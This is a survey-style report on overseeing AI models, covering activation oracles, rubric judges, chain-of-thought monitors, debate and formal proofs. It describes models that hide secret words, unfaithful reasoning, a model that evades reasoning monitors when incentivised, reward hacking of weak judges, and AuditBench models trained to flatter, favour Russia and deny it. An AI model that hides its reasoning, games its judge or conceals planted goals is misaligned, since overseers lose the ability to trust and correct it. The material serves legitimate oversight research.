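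### When the reader supplies the answer

If a reader can do well without the activations, its score doesn't show that it is reading them. Li and colleagues tested this with questions from earlier evaluations of readers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They compared Patchscopes and a reader trained on LatentQA with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the input text and the question. The table gives the average accuracy over six sets of questions.

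| Model | Patchscopes | Trained reader | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. It also averaged 0.64, so the activations gave the reader no overall advantage. A reader could therefore succeed on these questions by recovering the text and answering them itself.

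To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on facts about fictional people, such as their country of origin and favourite food. When the facts fit the stereotypes that the people's names suggest, the trained reader got 72% of countries right on Llama. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the reader's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When the attributes were invented as well as the people, the reader got nothing right, although the target had learned the facts.

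Li and colleagues then did the reverse and trained the reader on invented facts that the target had never seen. A reader that only reported the target's knowledge should have scored zero. Instead, the reader was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. Its average of 27% was slightly higher than the 24% it got when the target had also learned such facts. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each type of fact had at most ten possible answers, but the reader was still giving answers that the target could not have supplied.

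These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and readers with fairly narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled-facts test with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% on open models and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned these facts from their own training.

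Their secret-word test gives similar evidence. Each target was a copy of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A random guess from the 20 secret words would be right 5% of the time, and the oracle did not have the list. So reader models can report something that only the target has learned, but they do so unreliably. A correct answer also doesn't show which of the two models the knowledge came from.

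### Oracles that learned not to report a word

Training an oracle on a model can make the oracle worse at reading that model's activations, Bersia and Gaintseva found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026). An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might train an oracle on it expecting the opposite. The researchers studied 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Half the copies gave hints and half refused to help. The researchers trained an oracle on each copy and another on the original model.

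The results below are for copies that gave hints and had trained only on the guessing game. An answer counts as close if Claude Sonnet judged it related to the word.

| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact or close answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy that hides a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy that hides the same word | 35% | 51% |

The original oracle does far better here than the one in Karvonen and colleagues' test, probably because their target models had trained mostly on ordinary chat, which may leave a weaker trace of the word.

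Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracles trained on that same word. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off parts of what each oracle had learned, they located the failure in the middle-to-late layers, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. The oracles may have learned to ignore the trace of the hidden word because it was present in every training example, whatever the right answer was. They could also have inherited the habit of not naming the word, since Bersia and Gaintseva describe them as fine-tuned copies of the model under study.

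The evidence is limited because all the models came from one base model and the secrets were single words. Every oracle also did worse on the copies that refused to help, which narrowed the gaps between oracles. The probes that read the secret word from the target's activations were nearly perfect, but their training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned copies, so a probe might recognise the copy instead of the word.

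The planted-motive audit shows that the blind spot isn't inevitable. Its verbalizer also began as a copy of a model trained to conceal something, yet its descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. It is unclear whether the results differ because natural language autoencoders and oracles are trained on different tasks. An auditor could guard against a blind spot by also using an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it learned the secret, if one exists.

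### Better questions, measured confidence and readable intermediate text

Some of these faults come from the training questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions, so training on those questions rewards guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text.

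The new questions alone raised the oracle's score on the benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Combined with changes to the layers, the training text and the strength of the added activations, they raised it to 0.435. A separate score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. But the oracle still often invents details, and the improvement depends on another opaque model's predictions of what an activation might contain.

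An oracle's confidence would be useful if it showed when the answer was likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination of measure and oracle. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one about a model hiding the word "blue".

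Sampling the oracle twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. The right answer about "blue" came up in 15 of the 20 samples, which gave it a confidence of 75%, while the wrong one received 10%. Among the measures that let the oracle answer freely, this one's confidence best matched how often the answers were right. The researchers needed only five known secret words to tune the randomness of the sampling. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works even better, but then the oracle can't name anything that isn't on the list.

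Bauer and colleagues filtered their oracle's answers by how often repeated samples agreed. On a secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without the filter. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the answers remained. Out of 1,000 answers, the filter would therefore keep about 183 correct ones and discard about 283 correct ones.

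Agreement among samples can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time. For example, an oracle that infers someone's country from their name may give the same wrong answer in all twenty samples. Torrielli and colleagues chose secret words because each sample has an exact right answer, but an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such answers to calibrate against.

The two-stage system described earlier, which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, makes the reader's work easier to inspect. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing the question, and a second answers the question from that text without seeing the activation. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the system scored 0.625 on the gist of a text and 0.623 on details, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, for the reconstruction. The best earlier method scored 0.454 and 0.531. On clinical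 summaries, the two-stage system invented patient names far less often than earlier readers.

The scores may overstate the system's performance, because one model, Qwen3-32B, answered the questions, judged the answers and supplied most of the reward during training. The intermediate text also became less pleasant to read during the reward-based training, as the share of outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

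The design addresses the problem of whose knowledge a reader reports by limiting what the reader reads. A person can compare the reconstruction with the source text and see what the first model got wrong, but the auditor usually has that text already. Even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal a model's motive that appears nowhere in the text. Other researchers have built readers that pass the activation through a small set of learned concepts before answering, which gives a person something to inspect besides the input.

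## Can oversight by AI judges and monitors be understood without trusting a further model?

Some oversight methods use only text that the target model has written, such as its answers, its reasoning or its arguments in a debate, and not its activations. A person can therefore read the same material as the overseer, but the overseer is usually another language model.

| Form of oversight | What a person can read | What stays opaque |
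|---|---|---|
| Judge with a rubric | The rubric, the answer, the verdict and any reasons the judge gives | How the judge got from the rubric and the answer to the verdict |
| Monitor of written reasoning | The reasoning and the monitor's alarms | Whether the reasoning matches what the target computed, and how the monitor decides what is suspicious |
| Debate before a judge | Both sides' arguments and the verdict | How the debaters chose their arguments and, if the judge is a model, how it weighed them |

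### Judges with a written rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer must contain, so anyone can see the standard. The AI judge still has to decide whether a particular answer meets it. Nobody can follow how the judge decides, so researchers usually measure how often it agrees with people.

*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, compares the model Qwen3.6-27B with three legal experts who scored the same answers item by item. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.36% of items. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

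κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average κ was 0.589, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about half the items. The judge's agreement was therefore a little over halfway between chance and perfect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar raw agreement rate, over 80%, between strong judges and human preferences in general chat.

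The same paper lists several known biases. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Judges also recognise and favour their own text, and later work linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids the order effect, but a preference for familiar text is harder to remove, and reading the rubric would not reveal it.

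Clearer rubrics can make AI judges agree more with each other without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) split rubrics into smaller criteria, found the ones on which five AI judges disagreed most, and had another model rewrite them. On a collection of rated summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change (the rank correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

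Agreement among AI judges can also hide a question that the rubric leaves open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. All the raters largely agreed where the grading rules were explicit, but on points the rules didn't cover, the examiners split between two coherent readings and the AI judges overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. Someone who picks a judge for its agreement with the human panel will also get the majority's reading, and may never learn that a trained examiner disagreed.

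### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge is most useful when it detects errors that the model under review can't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much different models' mistakes overlap. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's measure has the same form, but it also accounts for whether two wrong answers are the same and how much probability each model gives each option.

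Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models also answered the same 8,707 questions as multiple choice, which gave a measure of their actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

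All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, including models from other families. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore only a partial remedy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

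An AI judge's approval can be much less reliable when the judge shares the explainer's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations, of which 700 are right. A judge accepts 90% of the right ones (630) and 10% of the wrong ones (30), so 630 of the 660 accepted explanations are right, or 95%. Now suppose the judge shares the explainer's error on half the wrong ones and accepts all 150 of them. It still accepts 10% of the other 150 (15) and the same 630 right ones, so 630 of the 795 accepted explanations are right, or 79%.

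Adding a second judge, and keeping only what both accept, helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent and not at all if it has the same blind spot:

| Judges | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, independent errors | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| One, shares half the explainer's errors | 630 | 165 | 79% |
| Two, independent errors | 567 | 3 | 99% |
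| Two, both share the same half | 567 | about 152 | 79% |

In the last row, the second judge rejects 63 correct explanations and almost none of the wrong ones. Judges from different families may do better. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small, varied judges matched human ratings more closely than one large judge.

An auditor who tested the single judge on explanations from some other model might measure the 10% error rate and miss the problem. She would do better to check a random 100 of the explanations the judge accepted. She should find about 5 wrong ones if the errors are independent and about 21 if they are shared. She doesn't need to understand the judge to do this, but she must be able to tell right explanations from wrong ones herself.

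### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. A chain-of-thought monitor reads this text, unlike the linear probes described earlier, and is usually a language model itself.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning may be informative. First, within a single step, a transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. It can carry a late result back to an early layer only by writing it down as text and reading it again, so the model has to use its text as working memory for any task that needs enough steps in sequence. Second, models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, though this tendency is less dependable because training could weaken it.

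Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stays in the activations. As with feature labels, finding something suspicious is much stronger evidence than finding nothing.

Researchers often test how complete a model's reasoning is by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

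Young ran the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models admitted the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor given only the answers would miss most of them.

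*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes evidence of unfaithful reasoning that doesn't depend on planted hints, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each with different reasoning. In that study, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

These rates don't directly show how often a monitor would miss misconduct. A model can follow a hint without any extended reasoning, so the test mostly measures its tendency to explain itself and provides little evidence about tasks where it must write its reasoning down. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A monitor looking for harm might therefore do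 better than an average over all hints suggests.

The measurements themselves rely on opaque models. Young's main method searched for key phrases and then used a panel of three language models to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance. A difference of ten points between two published rates may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models being tested.

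*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning directly for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains what the reader needs to reach the answer). The scorer is again a prompted language model, which makes it easy to track changes over time. But as with the simulation tests described earlier, the scores do not show whether people could follow the text.

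### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that this kind of monitoring might not last. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. The trade publication Forkast puts the score for this control at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

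According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI tested Astra both under ordinary conditions and with an incentive to evade monitoring. When given the incentive, Astra could sometimes avoid detection. OpenAI stresses that its concern rests largely on these adversarial tests, that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

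A model can behave better and still reveal less in its reasoning, but the two findings may not be fully separate. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging system relied on the written reasoning, part of the difference could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI concludes that researchers need auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

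Changes in model design could reduce how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer runs activations through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can perform more steps in sequence before it produces any text. Several safety researchers told Fortune that the precedent alarmed them more than the effect on Astra, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

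### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge's job should be easier than finding them alone, and the hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technical topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and the judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

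Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly helped more, but guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy. The study spread 507 people over five experiments, or about 100 per experiment. The margin of error for a group that size is around ten points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more heavily, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

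Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. None of the ways of combining several AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check.

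In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique. It tended to report the objection instead of testing it. A person can look for this in the judge's written verdict, although the verdict has the same limits as any other written reasoning. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

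People can also respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a framing meant to anchor the reader. Although every judge could read every argument, this moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten arguments that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

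The tests so far are of finished models. During training, a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, so that its reward goes up while its answers get worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted when there was no critic, but adding one kept the judge accurate for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

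The benefit depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them. Kenton and colleagues could measure the judge's accuracy because the problems had known answers, which they kept out of the debate training. On a task without known answers, they would have had no direct way to tell whether a rising reward meant better work.

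### Does the judge need to understand the debater?

A defender of debate can reply that nobody needs to understand the debaters if the judge can check the argument, just as nobody needed to understand the network in Duede's knot theory example. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency" and work out when it holds.

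They give the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. An organiser can pick requirements at random and check them against fixed records, regardless of any justification the model produces. If a tenth of the requirements fail, 29 independent random checks have only about a 5% chance of missing every failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If only one requirement in 1,000 fails, the same 29 checks would almost certainly miss it.

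People also make mistakes when they check. Suppose the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of her checks and rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails. With 29 checks, she would reject a perfect schedule about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.25). More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, so there may be no number of checks that catches enough false claims without rejecting too many true ones.

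Zhang and colleagues prove that such a review can limit the risk of accepting a false claim to a chosen level, however the model argues. But the person who sets it up must already know how likely each check is to let a false claim through. They allow an AI model to do the checking only if this chance has a known limit whatever strategy the other model uses. The agreement rates reported for AI judges are averages over particular sets of answers, so they don't provide such a limit. (A formal proof checker can.)

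An argument in ordinary language is also harder to split up than a schedule. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Another approach is to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) found that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

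The researchers then trained the model (the prover) against a much smaller one (the verifier) in repeated rounds. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it. Training both models required known answers. A prover is checkable if the verifier accepts its correct solutions (completeness) and no similar prover can get a wrong solution accepted (soundness). In practice the researchers could only approximate both properties.

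Over the rounds, people got better and faster at checking the solutions meant to be correct, although the training had involved only the small verifier. Solutions meant to deceive became harder for people to judge, though Kirchner and colleagues say that this part of the study may have been flawed. Easier checking also came with lower accuracy, a loss they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model trained this way solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness.

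Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. The pair got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Kim and Lee's own version of the single-model method got 22.3%, perhaps partly because the model had no room to reason before writing. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

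The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but nothing required it to keep the solver's reasoning. This is fine for a mathematics problem, because a person can check the new solution on its own. But when an auditor wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim, an argument that it has none can be easy to follow and still rest on claims about the model's workings that she cannot check.

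## Can a transparent check justify relying on an opaque tool?

Suppose an opaque program claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing how the program found those numbers. The same reasoning might justify using an opaque part in an interpretability pipeline. One part, the proposer, produces claims by any method, and people accept a claim only if another part, the checker, confirms it. If the checker never accepts a false claim, a bad proposer can waste people's time but can't cause them to accept something false.

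People then need to understand only the checker and the claim itself. With multiplication both are easy, but with neural networks neither is.

### Proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean are the clearest working example. A mathematician writes a statement in a formal language, and a person, a search program or a language model supplies a proof in the same language. Lean expands the proof into a complete record of its inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against a fixed set of logical rules.

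A proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a small independent program can check. A fault in the program that searches for proofs then can't get a false theorem accepted. A fault in the checker could, but experts can read its code, and a sceptic can run the same proof through a checker that somebody else wrote.

Two sets of OpenAI results in mathematics show the difference a transparent check makes. In February 2026 the company ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. An AI system also produced the arguments for the later results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but staff helped to formalise those proofs in Lean. Anyone with the Lean files can check the proofs with Lean's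 kernel, without trusting the model or the company.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 there, and a familiar-looking formula may mean something different. If a statement accidentally assumes something impossible, such as an even prime greater than 2, any conclusion follows from it, and Lean will accept a valid proof. Somebody who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, although this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

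### Compact proofs about small transformers

A proof about a neural network has to cover every input in some set, even though nobody will ever try most of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) show in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how an explanation of a network can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

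There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. It is infeasible for a language model, because even ten-word inputs from a 50,000-word vocabulary would give about 10⁴⁷ cases.

So the team looked at how the models worked. Each model put more attention on larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copied whatever it attended to. Given 5, 40, 41 and 12, a model puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so 41 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

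This explanation lets a proof skip most of the cases. For these transformers, Gross and colleagues showed that a model must be right about 5, 40, 41, 12 if it is right about every simpler sequence that keeps the maximum, the last number and at most one of the other numbers. The proof can therefore check combinations of three numbers instead of four. More aggressive proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

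| Proof | Approximate calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last two rows show how much a little understanding can improve a proof with the same amount of calculation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on *y*. When *y* is 0 the parts are 0 and 10, and when *y* is 1 they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses *y* = 0 for the first part and *y* = 1 for the second. Someone who notices that the second part depends mainly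 on *y* can add its average for each value of *y* to the first part before taking the minimum, and get 10.

The guaranteed accuracy also serves as a score for the explanation. Some of the proofs treat the models' attention as depending only on the size of the number. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models in which this simplification was more accurate, though even in the group where the relationship was clearest, the simplification's accuracy explained only about 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

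The method fails because of noise. A trained network contains many small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose ten steps in a row each multiply a number by a factor that may be off by 10%. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the result is typically off by about 30%. If they all push upwards, the result is about 2.6 times the correct value (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59), and the proof must allow for that. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. If so, it could be impossible to prove a perfectly safe network safe by this method, however well people understood the parts of it that make sense.

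### What later proofs cover

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, who had published different explanations of how small networks combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which accounts for features of both earlier ones.

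Their checker is a program that receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed accuracy. They designed it so that the guarantee holds whatever explanation it receives. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and no score differs by more than 2, the lead can shrink by at most 4, so the real network must still get the case right. A false explanation makes the differences large, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy, perhaps to zero, but the guarantee stays true. An opaque model could therefore write the explanations without anyone having to trust it.

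The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The team could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. But the proof ran only three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. For the other networks, a low guarantee could mean that the explanation fits badly or that the proof underestimates their accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a layer that earlier explanations of small arithmetic networks had left as a black box.

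Proofs about language models are much narrower. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the readable stand-ins that researchers use in place of a model's own computation. They call a sparse autoencoder faithful on a set of activations if, for every activation *h* in the set,

largest entry of |*h* − *ĥ*| ≤ δ

where *ĥ* is the copy and δ is small. In the earlier example, where *h* was (2, −1, 0.5) and the copy was (1.9, −0.9, 0), the largest difference is 0.5. The set contains the activations that arise when someone replaces words with synonyms, together with everything in between. An automatic search for bad cases shows that δ must be at least a certain size, and a verification program proves that it need not exceed another.

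On GPT-2, the proven δ for the autoencoder was below 1 at layer 1, about as much as the synonyms themselves changed the activations. At later layers it grew so large that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features mean much. The search for bad cases also found larger errors at those layers, so the growth was not only due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut its proven error by about 90%, but only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed.

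The researchers think the model is partly to blame, because GPT-2 changed its own next-word prediction in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. They have also checked layers only one at a time. To join the proofs, they would need each layer's proof to cover everything the previous layer can produce, and the set covered by the proof for the autoencoder they examined was about five times too small.

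In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved statements about attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to a repeated name. On 60 sentences, the first head attended mostly to the expected word every time, and the second did so 36 times. Zhang and colleagues then tried to prove that each head's main target would stay the same under every small change to the input numbers. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for the first head, but on only one for the second. Both heads fit the published description, so the proof added information that looking at examples had missed.

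The guarantee covers only tiny changes, though. Even changes two to four times larger reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different word, so the guarantee doesn't extend to changing a single word in a sentence. For deeper layers, the results also rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin, so they fall short of a proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that most methods for finding circuits (the parts of a network responsible for one behaviour) have no guarantee of either kind.

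### Checks that fall short of proof

Researchers currently can't prove most claims about large models, so they use weaker checks. The table ranks these checks by how directly each one tests the claim.

| Check | What people compare the claim with | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every input in a stated set | Whether the formal statement captures what people care about |
| Intervention | The target model's behaviour after a deliberate change | Other mechanisms and other inputs |
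| Planted behaviour | A known answer in a different model | Whether the target resembles the planted models |
| Agreement | The output of another method | Whether the methods share a flaw |

An intervention tests a prediction about the target model itself. For example, Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values to see whether the model would answer with a different year. If the intervention produces the answer researchers wrote down beforehand, and a random change of the same size doesn't, the claim has passed a real test, however opaque the tool was.

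A pass shows that the neurons matter, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that they may be only one of several mechanisms that jointly produce the behaviour. A failure is also ambiguous, because a second mechanism may have supplied the answer when the first one changed. The survey adds that finding a mechanism this way doesn't guarantee that researchers can control the behaviour, and that a change that works in one model may not work in another. Researchers also need a prediction specific enough to test, such as "these neurons represent the year" rather than "the model is planning something".

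### What planted behaviour can test

Pando, with its hidden decision rules, and the audit of the model that tried to please its graders both tested a tool against an answer that researchers had planted. A tool that passes such a test could still be wrong about a new model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. It taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct.

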